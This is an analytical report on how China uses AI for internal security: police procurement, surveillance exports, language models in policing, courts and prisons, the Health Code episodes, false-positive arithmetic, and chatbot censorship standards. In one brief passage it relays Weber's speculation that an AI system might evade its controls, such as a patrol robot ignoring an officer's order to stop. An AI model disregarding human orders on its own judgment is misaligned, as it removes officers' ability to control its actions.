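A rough calculation from the paper's data suggests that police contracts had a modest effect, adding less than a tenth to the output of the facial-recognition industry, which is only one part of Chinese AI. Public security agencies gave 919 companies their first government contract. If each company gained 10 products as a result, the total gain would be about 9,200. By comparison, companies that never won a contract registered about 88,000 products over the period, and those that did had registered about 22,000 before their first one. Effects lasting beyond two years would raise this estimate, and counting only contracts that followed unrest would lower it.

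If police buy AI because of unrest, and AI reduces unrest, then successful purchases remove the reason to buy more. Innovation would continue only if officials kept buying in quiet times. They may well do so, out of fear or to use up their budgets, but then fear and budgets would sustain the industry, and protests would matter much less.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance abroad

Exports could sustain demand for surveillance AI when local governments stop buying it, and could also help other autocracies survive. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) identified 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mostly from news reports and company announcements. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies and the United States to 57.

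American sales of surveillance AI went mainly to established democracies, while China's were split almost evenly between established democracies and a group of autocracies and weak democracies. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a country in the second group. American exports showed no such pattern. Three American companies have restricted sales of surveillance AI, but the pattern predates the first of those restrictions, in 2018.

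Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy facial-recognition technology from China in years of unrest, by about 7 to 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of unrest. They bought more Chinese weapons in those years too. Established democracies did not respond to unrest in this way, and no similar rise was found in purchases from the United States.

Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. This is the pattern we would expect if the imports helped entrench regimes, but the sample is small. Even if the imports made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

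The direction of causation is also unclear. A government determined to stay in power will buy cameras and weapons and also rig elections, and any of these could keep it there. Beraja and colleagues accept this, and treat the imports and the decline in election quality as joint results of a government's drive for control. They found a similar but less certain decline in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest. When two powers sell the technology, a refusal by one may do little more than send the customer to the other.

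### Language models grew up without the police

The procurement records end in 2019, when China's AI industry centred on facial recognition. It now centres on language models, and the second half of the loop, in which police contracts help companies innovate, does not describe them well.

China's leading AI developers got their money from sources other than surveillance purchases. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, paid for DeepSeek's early models. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its e-commerce and cloud businesses, and Moonshot raised money from venture capitalists and technology companies, including Alibaba. Z.ai is the closest to an exception because funds owned by city governments have invested in it. But those cities were backing a promising local industry, as many governments do, rather than buying a policing system.

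Police data is also much less useful for language models, which learn mainly from text and computer code, most of it from the internet, and gain little from street video. CSIS noted that in some areas of AI, data may already matter less than computing power. Police departments that share face data with a company can't also supply it with advanced chips. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* calls computing power arguably the most fundamental input, and says China lacks it because of export controls and a shortage of funding.

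Police now buy systems built on language models, as well as cameras and face-matching software. Private companies had already developed these models for other customers when the police began buying them. Many of the best Chinese models are also free to download, so a police force can hire a contractor to adapt one without paying the company that trained it. AI may therefore continue to help the police while police spending does little to help the developers.

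In theory, the relationship can reverse. *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) models a government that is bad at extracting data from social and economic life. In that case, AI, output and welfare decline as authoritarianism deepens.

The later history of the surveillance companies also suggests that police demand was a weak basis for an AI business. Revenue at SenseTime, once the most prominent Chinese facial-recognition company, fell from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.8 billion in 2024, and the company lost money every year in that period. By 2024, nearly two-thirds of its revenue came from generative AI. Megvii applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2019 and in Shanghai in 2021, and gave up on the Shanghai listing in 2024. Hikvision, the giant camera maker, stayed profitable, but its 2024 profit of about 12 billion yuan was more than a quarter lower than in 2021.

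Surveillance work itself caused some of these companies' problems. The United States put several of them on a trade blacklist for supplying technology used against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which made it harder for them to buy American components. Local governments also had less to spend once China's property market slumped, which hurt companies that depended on police contracts.

It is harder to tell whether the earlier tilt towards computer vision (the branch of AI that interprets images) helped or hurt China. Chinese companies certainly succeeded in that field, taking the top four places in an American government test of facial-recognition accuracy that Beraja and colleagues cite. CSIS found that Chinese systems did particularly well in facial-recognition contests in 2020 and 2021 but ranked lower in language. That is what one would expect if police demand had drawn talent and money away from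 language research just before language became the most important part of AI. Beraja and colleagues say they can't test this because they studied only facial-recognition companies.

Some of the investment in facial recognition carried over to language models. Yan Junjie, who founded the language-model company MiniMax, had been a vice-president at the facial-recognition company SenseTime, and engineers who have trained large vision systems know a good deal about training large models of any kind. The focus on surveillance may have slowed China at the start, but it doesn't seem to have done lasting harm, since Chinese models are now only months behind American ones.

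## Language models in Chinese policing, courts and prisons

Since 2023, Chinese police, prosecutors and prisons have been adding language models to their older systems, and many adopted DeepSeek's models in 2025. A laid-off worker in Shanghai who gathers former colleagues to demand their unpaid wages could now encounter AI at every stage, from the street where the group meets to the prison where he might be held.

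No real suspect would encounter all of these systems, because adoption varies from place to place. The evidence for them also varies in strength. A contract shows that a government paid for something, a patent shows only that somebody designed it, and a sales pitch may not show even that. ASPI, whose report traces the route from police to prison, warns that both officials and companies have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do.

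### Cameras, phones and hotel records

Cameras are the most firmly established part of the system. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million of them, or one for every two people. There is no official total, but outside estimates are generally in the hundreds of millions.

A camera image of a face is more useful to the police if they can connect it with other records. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes how they do this, based on a 2018 Tsinghua University handbook with screenshots of a police system in Hunan province. An officer with a login and the right permissions could look up someone's hotel stays, train and plane journeys, phone calls and bank records without a court order. The system also warned officers when a "high risk" person arrived in their area.

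Police are still buying such tools. SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company, won a $2 million contract to help the southern city of Dongguan build profiles of mobile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact lists, according to Wang in *China's security state sells an AI dream*.

In Shanghai, the worker's group might first appear on a "city brain", a platform that combines data from across a city or district. Pudong district's platform tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to illegal waste disposal, and by 2021 was reportedly connected to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, ordered an addition from the technology company Baidu to detect crowds and raise an alarm. The order also called for the platform to find illegally parked cars and street vendors and "intelligently enforce the law" against them. If the software issued the fines itself,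 that would be automated enforcement, but ASPI found no clear account of how it works in practice or what kind of crowd sets off the alarm.

### Predicting a protest

Police have little time to respond if they are alerted only after a crowd has formed, and China's leaders have wanted earlier warning for years. In 2017 the security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed the Party's top leadership on using AI to predict threats to social order (Schwarck 2017, *Behind the Golden Shield*). Much of the recent evidence for such prediction still comes from patents.

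China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes several systems, including one designed by the Fujian Police Academy that takes in sound, video and official reports and flags a "potential mass incident" as it starts to develop. If the system misses one, it goes back over the recordings to improve. This is closer to fast detection than to prediction, since people must already be gathering.

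Other designs try to identify individuals in advance. A university in Chongqing designed a system for petitioners, people who ask the authorities to put right a wrong, often one committed by a local official. Sensors in the offices where petitioners meet officials would monitor sound and video for strong emotion and alert the police. The system would also rate someone as high risk for posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, going without steady work for over a year, or staying indoors for seven days or more. Our laid-off worker could meet all three conditions without planning anything. The rule about staying indoors resembles one in Xinjiang, where the police platform flagged people who seldom used their front door.

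A third proposal, from Guizhou Normal University, would use OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents" from reports of a person's personality, long-term emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences". China Media Project says it is unclear whether the authorities will fully deploy any of these systems.

An episode in Henan province in 2024 suggests that watching a crowd is easier than predicting how it will develop. Tens of thousands of students took up cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away. Weber writes that the authorities watched the rides with drones and cameras for weeks but were still shocked by their popularity, and abruptly banned them once bicycles were clogging the highway. The students were waving national flags and looking for breakfast, so this was hardly a test of how the police handle dissent. But the cameras seem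 to have worked, and better ones wouldn't have stopped officials from misjudging how fast the fad would grow.

### Police assistants, drones and robots

Language models are most useful to the police for going through records that officers have no time to read. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek's models, often to assess risks, dispatch officers and analyse data. The bureau in Weiyuan, a county in the north-western province of Gansu, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles to help decide where to send police. These are the bureaus' own descriptions, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute judges that police and city platforms are still at a fairly early stage in using generative AI.

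Companies claim that their products can do more. At a conference that Wang attended in Beijing, a representative of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, told police that its software could infer when someone was talking indirectly about a crime. At a police equipment show in June, the camera maker Tiandy demonstrated a device that it said could measure the heart rate and blood pressure of up to six people in about ten seconds, with more than 90% accuracy. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company recommended the device for rooms where suspects wait for interrogation.

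Such products may deter people even if they work badly. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance doesn't need to be very accurate, because people who believe they are being watched think twice about what they do.

Chinese police already use drones and robots. Police in Jiujiang reported in 2024 that they had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres. In March 2025, police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot, Bin Xiaoxin, which works alongside drones, four-legged robots and driverless vehicles. Police in Wuxi have a squad of robots that direct traffic, answer questions and carry supplies, and say they have developed more than 20 specialised robot dogs. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports a plan for these robots to patrol residential areas independently.

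None of these machines can arrest the worker. According to Weber, police robots may identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, but the police follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders". He expects robots to eventually arrest dissidents. That would be a much larger change than anything in use so far, because officers now make the arrests and could refuse.

### Prosecutors and judges

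If the police detain the worker, his case goes into Shanghai's 206 System, which iFlytek developed and the city launched in 2019. It links data from police, prosecutors and courts, checks the evidence, and advises on whether to arrest a suspect and whether a sentence can be suspended. Two academics with inside access studied data from 2018 to 2021 and found that the system used more than 50 variables to inform decisions such as detention and bail, including details of the alleged crime and the suspect's job, assets and credit history. The unemployed worker might therefore look riskier than a colleague accused of the same thing who had found a new job.

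His lawyer could do little to challenge the system's recommendation. The academics found that prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended, but did not fully disclose its data, models or accuracy.

Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models, which they began training in 2023 on more than 200,000 legal documents. In March 2025 they added DeepSeek. The resulting system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, or to propose probation when it recommends prison, must give reasons and submit a form for a superior's approval.

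In both examples, the prosecutor is more lenient than the model. The rule may also cover prosecutors who are harsher than the model, but it still makes leniency more work and puts it on record. As in Xinjiang, officials keep the final decision, but their superiors can more easily see which of them are lenient.

Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, according to the country's top prosecuting body, so AI can hardly make convictions more certain. It could affect who stays in detention before trial, how long sentences are and how quickly cases are handled. Anhui province reported that a system it launched in April 2025 for common offences such as theft and dangerous driving cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50–70%.

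Judges have been more cautious with AI, at least in official policy. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told every court to develop an AI system by 2025, but said AI would never make rulings. The most ambitious system is in Shenzhen, where software covers 85 steps of a trial and drafts the judgment from information the judge has confirmed. It began with only civil and commercial cases, so it would not have drafted the verdict in a protester's criminal trial, but the court says it aims to extend the system to every kind of case.

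### Monitoring prisoners

State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in August 2023. They are best known for constantly tracking each prisoner's location. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou also introduced a facial-recognition roll call that flags prisoners who appear angry so that a psychologist can intervene.

The prison administration in Fujian said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to predict prisoners' behavior by connecting their personal characteristics, communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. In its advertising, a company called Tipsoft offers to score each prisoner's dangerousness, "viciousness" and difficulty of reform.

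Prisons already watched inmates closely, so the main change is that guards now try to learn what inmates feel. ASPI worries that prisoners could suffer for showing an ordinary emotion, whatever they do. A system that mistakes grief for anger would make this worse, and a prisoner has little chance of correcting the mistake.

### Why the Party wants AI in internal security

The Chinese government argues that AI makes people safer. Ji reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety. The article describes models that look for signs of fraud, such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts, and warn local police in time to stop a victim transferring money. It also describes earthquake alerts that reach more than 400 million people. Some of these systems probably do make people safer.

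The national total of recorded cases can't show how much of the fall in crime was due to AI, because crime can fall for many reasons and the total also depends on what people report and what the police choose to record. A better test would compare places that adopted these tools early with similar places that adopted them late. Even if AI did cause the fall, fewer thefts and frauds would not by themselves make the Party's rule more secure, although the public might be grateful for them.

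Rinaldi and Mei (2026) offer a more political explanation in the RAND report *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*. Decades of economic and social change have made threats to the regime harder to manage. Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the bureaucracy that carries it out. The Party therefore increasingly relies on "intelligentization", its term for using AI in security work.

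A county police bureau answers both to the police above it and to the county's own leaders, and different departments often keep separate databases. Rinaldi and Mei call AI platforms a workaround for this arrangement rather than a restructuring of it. A platform can give Beijing a better view of what all these bodies are doing without changing who answers to whom.

Reports to China's leaders normally pass through several layers of officials, who may play down a riot or overstate a success. Weber describes the leaders' hope of seeing events more directly through cameras, whose data can reach a command centre without passing through those officials. Cross-provincial systems already share data in the regions around Beijing (109 million people) and Shanghai (174 million), but news from Tibet still has to pass through the bureaucracy.

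The workaround is vulnerable because local bodies still supply much of the data. NetAskari reports that poor data entry by local police was long one of the main problems with these systems. Officials who used to slant their reports could also leave a camera broken or fail to log a complaint. AI may make this harder to hide, but officials would still have the same motive to do it.

Rinaldi and Mei warn that the push for AI, though meant to eliminate old vulnerabilities, may create new ones. Weber suggests that police may come to rely on systems they don't understand, and that an AI system might evade its controls. For example, a patrol robot might ignore an officer's order to stop a chase because the order seemed inefficient. Weber also suggests that the Party, which has long let people blame local officials for their troubles, could lose that excuse, because citizens may ask why Beijing does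 nothing if it can see everything.

Blame seems the most immediate of these problems, since it could arise without further advances in AI. The worker with unpaid wages would have reason to be angry with the central government as well as his city.

### Millions of informants

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, told China Leadership Monitor that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and organisation, which he thinks the focus on technology overlooks. His figures are rough because he compiled them from local government yearbooks.

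| Group | Pei's estimate |
|---|---|
| Uniformed police | about 2 million |
| Agents of the police's domestic security bureau | about 100,000 |
| Ordinary informants | 9.8–15.4 million |
| People on the two main watch lists | 7.3–12.7 million |

China has few secret police for its population. East Germany's Stasi employed 0.6% of the population full-time, and China would need 8.4 million agents to match that ratio, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). The Communist Party manages with far fewer because it can call on universities, state companies, neighbourhood committees and informants, most of whom it doesn't pay. It also pays "grid attendants", who each patrol an area of about 1,000 people and report problems through a phone app.

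Pei argues that technology is easier to evade than informants. In an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, he said that a mask can defeat a facial-recognition camera and aluminium foil can block a phone's signal, but nobody can be sure which colleagues are informing. Cameras are also expensive to maintain, and local governments, which pay for about 85% of domestic security, are short of money.

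He sees two limits to the whole system, including both its human and technical parts. It watches people the authorities already consider a threat, so it can't predict new threats. It also works well only while those people are few. He thinks the system could be overwhelmed if an economic slump doubled their share of the population from about 1% to 2%.

Security agencies are trying to overcome the first of these limits. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 procurement records on surveillance in China's border regions and Hong Kong. The terms that appear in the study include "Eliminate Unseen Threats". Buying a system for that purpose doesn't mean that it works.

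Weber largely accepts Pei's account of the present. He agrees that intimidation works best when someone visits dissidents at home, and that robots do not yet make these visits. But he expects drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots to fill this gap. Software is also starting to carry out decisions, in addition to monitoring. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system, starting with the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan, in which a "superagent" directs AI agents to do this. People still set the goals and approve crucial decisions.

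Weber imagines that after a protest, an officer could use a single order to have a system like this identify everyone who took part, keep them off public transport, message their friends with warnings to stay away, and assign each protester a daily hour of questioning and indoctrination with a chatbot. No city is known to do this. Most of the steps would need only data and services that the state can already access.

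### What AI agents could replace

Analysts would probably be the easiest to replace. They mostly read reports, connect records and decide what deserves attention, and language models can already do much of this work. East Germany's secret police collected more information than their analysts could process, and Weber thinks computers and AI have made that problem trivial.

AI agents could replace some informants more easily than others. Pei finds that only about 3% of what ordinary informants report concerns known enemies of the Party, such as dissidents, and the rest is about what is going on in society. AI agents that read messages, complaints and grid attendants' reports could supply much of the latter. They would be less able to replace the spies whom police place inside underground churches or dissident groups, because an AI agent could pose as a sympathiser in an online chat but couldn't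 join a prayer meeting in someone's flat.

Physical surveillance would be the hardest to automate. Pei says local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target around sensitive dates. Doing this for everyone on the watch lists would take roughly 37 to 64 million people, so the state has to reserve it for a few. Software could track the rest through their phones and cancel their train tickets, which would be cheaper but less thorough.

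The biggest effect might come in a crisis. Doubling the number of people under watch would overwhelm human watchers, but AI agents could follow twice as many people if given more computing power. Pei's second limit would then be much weaker, just when the regime most needed surveillance. His first limit might weaken less. An agent that reads everyone's messages could find unknown opponents, but it would also flag many harmless people, and officers would still have to decide whom to visit.

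The regime might also lose something by replacing its informants. Recruiting people ties them to the Party through favours as well as fear, and a neighbour who reports gossip may also explain what people are angry about.

Pei attributes the Party's hold on power since 1989 only partly to surveillance, because a booming economy also kept most people fairly satisfied. He thinks the only plausible threat to Xi's rule today comes from insiders. AI could help Xi against insiders too, since tools that check on police and prosecutors could also check on more senior officials.

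But it could also make one of those insiders more dangerous. The Party now spreads surveillance among several agencies so that they watch one another and none becomes too strong. If AI agents took over the work of millions of informants and analysts and sent everything they collected to one platform, the few people running it would know more about their colleagues than any Chinese security chief ever has.

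## China's Health Code and the 2022 protests: the errors of automated control

China came closest to automating enforcement for its whole population during the pandemic, with an app called the Health Code. It gave each user a colour, usually green, yellow or red, based on data such as test results, recent movements and contact with infected people. People scanned a code at the door of a shop, office or station, and their colour determined whether they could go in. A red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home.

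Xinjiang's policing platform left decisions to officials, but software usually made the Health Code's decisions, and a guard only had to look at a screen. This made mistakes hard to correct. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes people who had to quarantine because of a red code, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. As early as March 2020, a Chinese news site reported that errors in phone location data had put users in quarantine.

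### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province shut their online banking services and stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. By June, depositors from other parts of China were travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Several told Luo (2022) that their health codes had been green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at the city's main station.

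Only infected people and their close contacts were supposed to get red codes. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the city's discipline authorities found that 1,317 depositors had received one. Of these, 446 were already in Zhengzhou, and the others had scanned the city's code from elsewhere. One woman said the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red.

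Two officials in the city's epidemic prevention department had ordered the change. The three who carried it out included the head of a "stability maintenance" office, which works to prevent unrest, and an employee of the city's big data bureau. The authorities removed one of the five from his post, demoted another and disciplined the rest. But more depositors got red codes three weeks later, Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported, and many said the codes turned green as soon as they called a city hotline. A protest over the frozen accounts still went ahead in July and ended in violence.

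Officials had a list of people they wanted to keep away from the 2022 protests, and they changed those people's health codes to red by hand. The software didn't misjudge anyone, though Anastasopoulos and Lian present this as a failure of automated control. The red codes probably kept some people away, but anyone who followed the news learned that a red code might have nothing to do with a virus.

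### The White Paper protests

In October 2022, shortly before a Party congress, Peng Lifa hung banners from a bridge in Beijing denouncing the "zero covid" policy and Xi Jinping. In late November, ten people died in a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, and many Chinese blamed the lockdown there. Protests broke out in several cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words.

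On 7 December, the government announced the biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The protests probably hastened this decision, but it is hard to say by how much, because the economic and administrative strain of zero covid was also growing.

China's cameras had not prevented the crowds from forming, but surveillance was more useful to the police afterwards. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities detained or pressured some participants even as they relaxed the health rules. Some protesters in Beijing told journalists that police had traced them through phone signals recorded near the protests. Peng received a nine-year prison sentence, according to Civicus Monitor.

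### Ten threats among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that errors are unavoidable when a state tries to predict who will cause trouble. A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which police act. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives, and the people wrongly flagged, along with their families, may turn against the regime. Raising it produces more false negatives, meaning the system misses more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They expect rulers to swing between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening it, as Beijing did in December 2022.

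They also say that better AI can't solve the problem, because real threats are so rare. Their example is a population of a million people that includes ten real threats. Suppose a test correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It will flag nearly all of the ten, but also 1% of the 999,990 innocent people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a real threat. At the same rate, a scan of all 1.4 billion people in China would flag 14 million innocent people, more than the highest estimate of the number of people on the police's two main watch lists.

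The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a single test. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it will clear 99% of the innocent people the first one flagged.

| Independent 99% tests passed through | Innocent people still flagged | Real threats still flagged (average) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 10,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
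| Two | about 100 | 9.8 | 1 in 11 |
| Three | about 1 | 9.7 | 9 in 10 |

More computing power can therefore help a great deal, contrary to what Anastasopoulos and Lian claim. A police force could scan everyone with a program that needs little computing power, then have a language model read the full records of the 10,000 people the program flagged.

The table's figures hold only if the two tests are independent. Suppose half of the 10,000 innocent people share a trait that makes both tests flag them, such as frequent calls to a relative abroad. The second test would then leave about 5,050 of them on the list instead of 100. Two programs that use the same police records will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller than the table shows.

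False positives also matter to the regime only if they harm it. The Party was willing to detain large numbers of innocent people in Xinjiang, who belonged to a minority that most Chinese people rarely meet. It had more reason to worry about mistakes in the Health Code, which affected everyone.

The arithmetic also explains why surveillance worked better after the White Paper protests than before them. If 2,000 phones were near a protest and half belonged to protesters, a 99% accurate test would identify 990 of the protesters and wrongly flag 10 bystanders. Few of the people flagged would be bystanders because threats are much more common in a crowd that has already gathered than in the whole population. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people once the state has a suspect.

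### Citizens who adapt

Rarity alone can't show that better AI won't help, so the argument has to rest on citizens changing their behaviour to avoid detection and on distortions in the data the state collects.

People who know that police look for certain words, routes or contacts will avoid them. They may use slang, leave their phones at home or meet in person. A model trained on past dissent may therefore miss new forms of it. When the Ministry of State Security blamed foreign forces this year for encouraging young Chinese people to "lie flat" (to give up on striving for success), a popular vlogger said he wanted to report those forces for failing to pay him. Taken literally, his remark was an offer to cooperate with the ministry. But Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* reports that censors have since removed such responses.

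Adaptation also has drawbacks for citizens. If censors can't read a code, many potential supporters can't either. The blank paper worked because everyone understood it, so it couldn't fool officials for long. Leaving a phone at home makes it harder to organise, and in Xinjiang giving up a smartphone was grounds for suspicion.

The best evidence on distorted data comes from the political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The more a state represses speech, the less its data reveal about what people think and the worse its AI performs, which Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem". As Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang used a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company to score 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. The model became less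 accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people began to say things they had kept to themselves. Training it on more censored posts barely helped.

Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could speak more freely, improved the model significantly. A free rival can therefore unintentionally help an autocracy by producing examples of the speech its censors need to recognise. This help is limited because people write differently on foreign platforms. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) says such data don't fully make up for the bias. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly to avoid giving the censors more coded language to learn from.

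Chinese companies now train large language models on text from around the world, so these models probably have some of this advantage already. They are also better than older censorship software at working out what an unfamiliar phrase means from its context. The data problem remains, but it is probably smaller than when Eddie Yang ran his test.

### What officials tell the ruler

Bad data can mislead the ruler as well as the censor. Local officials may hide protests, or exaggerate threats if their superiors demand vigilance, and citizens hide their complaints. A model trained on these records would predict calm where officials had hidden protests and danger where they had exaggerated threats. Its precise numbers might make both predictions look more trustworthy than they are.

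In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI can worsen autocrats' decisions by reinforcing what they already believe. For example, if police search one district more than others, they will record more offences there, and software trained on those records will send them back to that district. Similar loops occur in democracies, but Farrell argues that autocracies have far fewer open critics to correct them. He calls the essay's arguments plausibility claims, which is fair because they were not systematically tested.

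A ruler could try to avoid such mistakes by appointing competent advisers. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains that a weak ruler may prefer not to, because a competent adviser is better at judging which plotters might succeed and so knows when he would gain from betrayal. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) adds the effects of repression. In its model, an adviser receives a signal about whether the ruler is vulnerable. If the adviser hides a warning, the ruler takes no precautions and loses power if the danger is real.

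Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time. If an adviser's signals are right 90% of the time, a warning means a 69% chance that the ruler is vulnerable, so an adviser who wants a place in the next government may well risk betraying him. If the adviser's signals are right only 60% of the time, a warning means a 27% chance, and he is more likely to stay loyal. But this adviser will miss 40% of real dangers, compared with 10% for the better one.

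Repression makes rulers more willing to accept that trade. It reduces the chance of a challenge, but a ruler who has repressed his opponents can expect worse treatment if they win. He therefore values loyalty more, gets worse advice and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin apply this to Vladimir Putin, who gave senior posts to former bodyguards and ignored experts who doubted the invasion of Ukraine. They chose most of their examples for their bad outcomes, so the examples illustrate the theory but don't test it. They also cite broader evidence that autocrats' policies get worse towards the end of their rule.

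Such mistakes don't always bring down a regime. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a catastrophic famine and nearly cost him his dominance, according to Egorov and Sonin, but the Party stayed in power.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari took the opposite view in 2018, arguing that AI could turn the concentration of information, a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into a decisive advantage. Egorov and Sonin's model suggests one reason he might be right. Human advisers betray a ruler because they hope to do well under the next one, but an AI adviser need not have that hope. If it reliably served the ruler, he could have a competent adviser without the risk of betrayal. The AI could also use cameras, phone signals and electricity meters to check what local officials reported.

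But the ruler would instead have to trust the people who build, train and maintain the system, and they would have careers to think about. Since March 2022, large Chinese platforms have had to register certain recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator, but they do this partly through self-assessments, so the central government still depends on what the platforms choose to report. Phone signals can show that a crowd has gathered more easily than they can show why it is angry or how many people at home agree with it. AI could probably correct false reports about visible events sooner than it could reveal beliefs that people are afraid to express.

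### Counting protests since 2022

Protests are one of the few public signs of those beliefs. The China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House, has counted them since June 2022 using news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. The Strategist calls the monitor the last public database of grassroots protests in China.

| Period | Events recorded | Change from a year earlier |
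|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,704 | not given |
| 2025 | 5,343 | +44% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

The annual totals come from Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025 Issue 11*. The latest count, 16,845 events since June 2022, comes from *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Workers led 44% of the protests in the latest quarter and homeowners led 27%. Most of these protests were about issues such as unpaid wages, housing and land rather than the Party's right to rule.

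The drop in recorded events in 2026 may reflect censorship rather than fewer protests. In February, the internet regulator ordered platforms to suppress content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half compared with the year before the campaign. That could account for most of the drop, though the number of protests may also have fallen.

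Censorship also affects which protests get counted. When Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of 2025, two-thirds had disappeared. Deletion rates were especially high for posts about Beijing and Xinjiang and for posts showing police violence, so the count probably misses many of the most politically important protests.

Surveillance hasn't stopped people from protesting. The 2025 total averages about 15 events a day, and the true number must be higher. This is compatible with the finding that police purchases of facial recognition reduce unrest, since there might have been more protests without them.

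Some protests grew because of how police responded. In Chongqing in June 2026, hundreds of people protested over a man who had abused and killed cats and dogs. Police detained some of them on the first day, which drew more people into the streets, and the protest lasted four days before the authorities broke it up. This supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's view that repression can provoke a backlash, though the police detained actual protesters, not people wrongly flagged by software.

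The number of protests is a poor measure of the risk that the regime will fall. The White Paper protests account for a tiny share of the events in the database, but they challenged national policy, and some participants called for Xi to step down. Thousands of protests over wages and apartments have posed no comparable challenge.

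## Chinese language models and the Party line

Surveillance can identify people who have turned against a regime, but it does little to keep everyone else loyal. The Communist Party has long used schools, newspapers and censorship to maintain loyalty, and it now has chatbots as well. An ideologically constrained model is a language model that its developers have trained or filtered to keep to a state's political line. Chinese rules require every chatbot open to the public to be constrained in this way. If these models work as the Party hopes, they could make both citizens and officials less likely to change their beliefs.

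### What the rules require

China's rules for chatbots grew out of its registry of recommendation algorithms, which since 2022 has covered software that could sway public opinion by choosing what users see. In August 2023, the Interim Measures extended this approach to generative AI. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the central clause, Article 4, which requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image.

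Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a company launching a new chatbot must file its algorithm with the national internet regulator and the service itself with the regulator's provincial office. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, 796 services had completed the provincial filing by the end of February 2026.

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Many, such as terrorism and breaches of privacy, would worry any government, but others are political, including subverting state power and "harming the national image". An appendix specifies how large a company's tests should be and what counts as a pass.

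| Tool | Minimum size | Update at least | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned keywords | 10,000 | every week | none |
| Questions that might draw out a bad answer | 2,000 | every month | at least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | every month | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | every month | refuses at most 5% |

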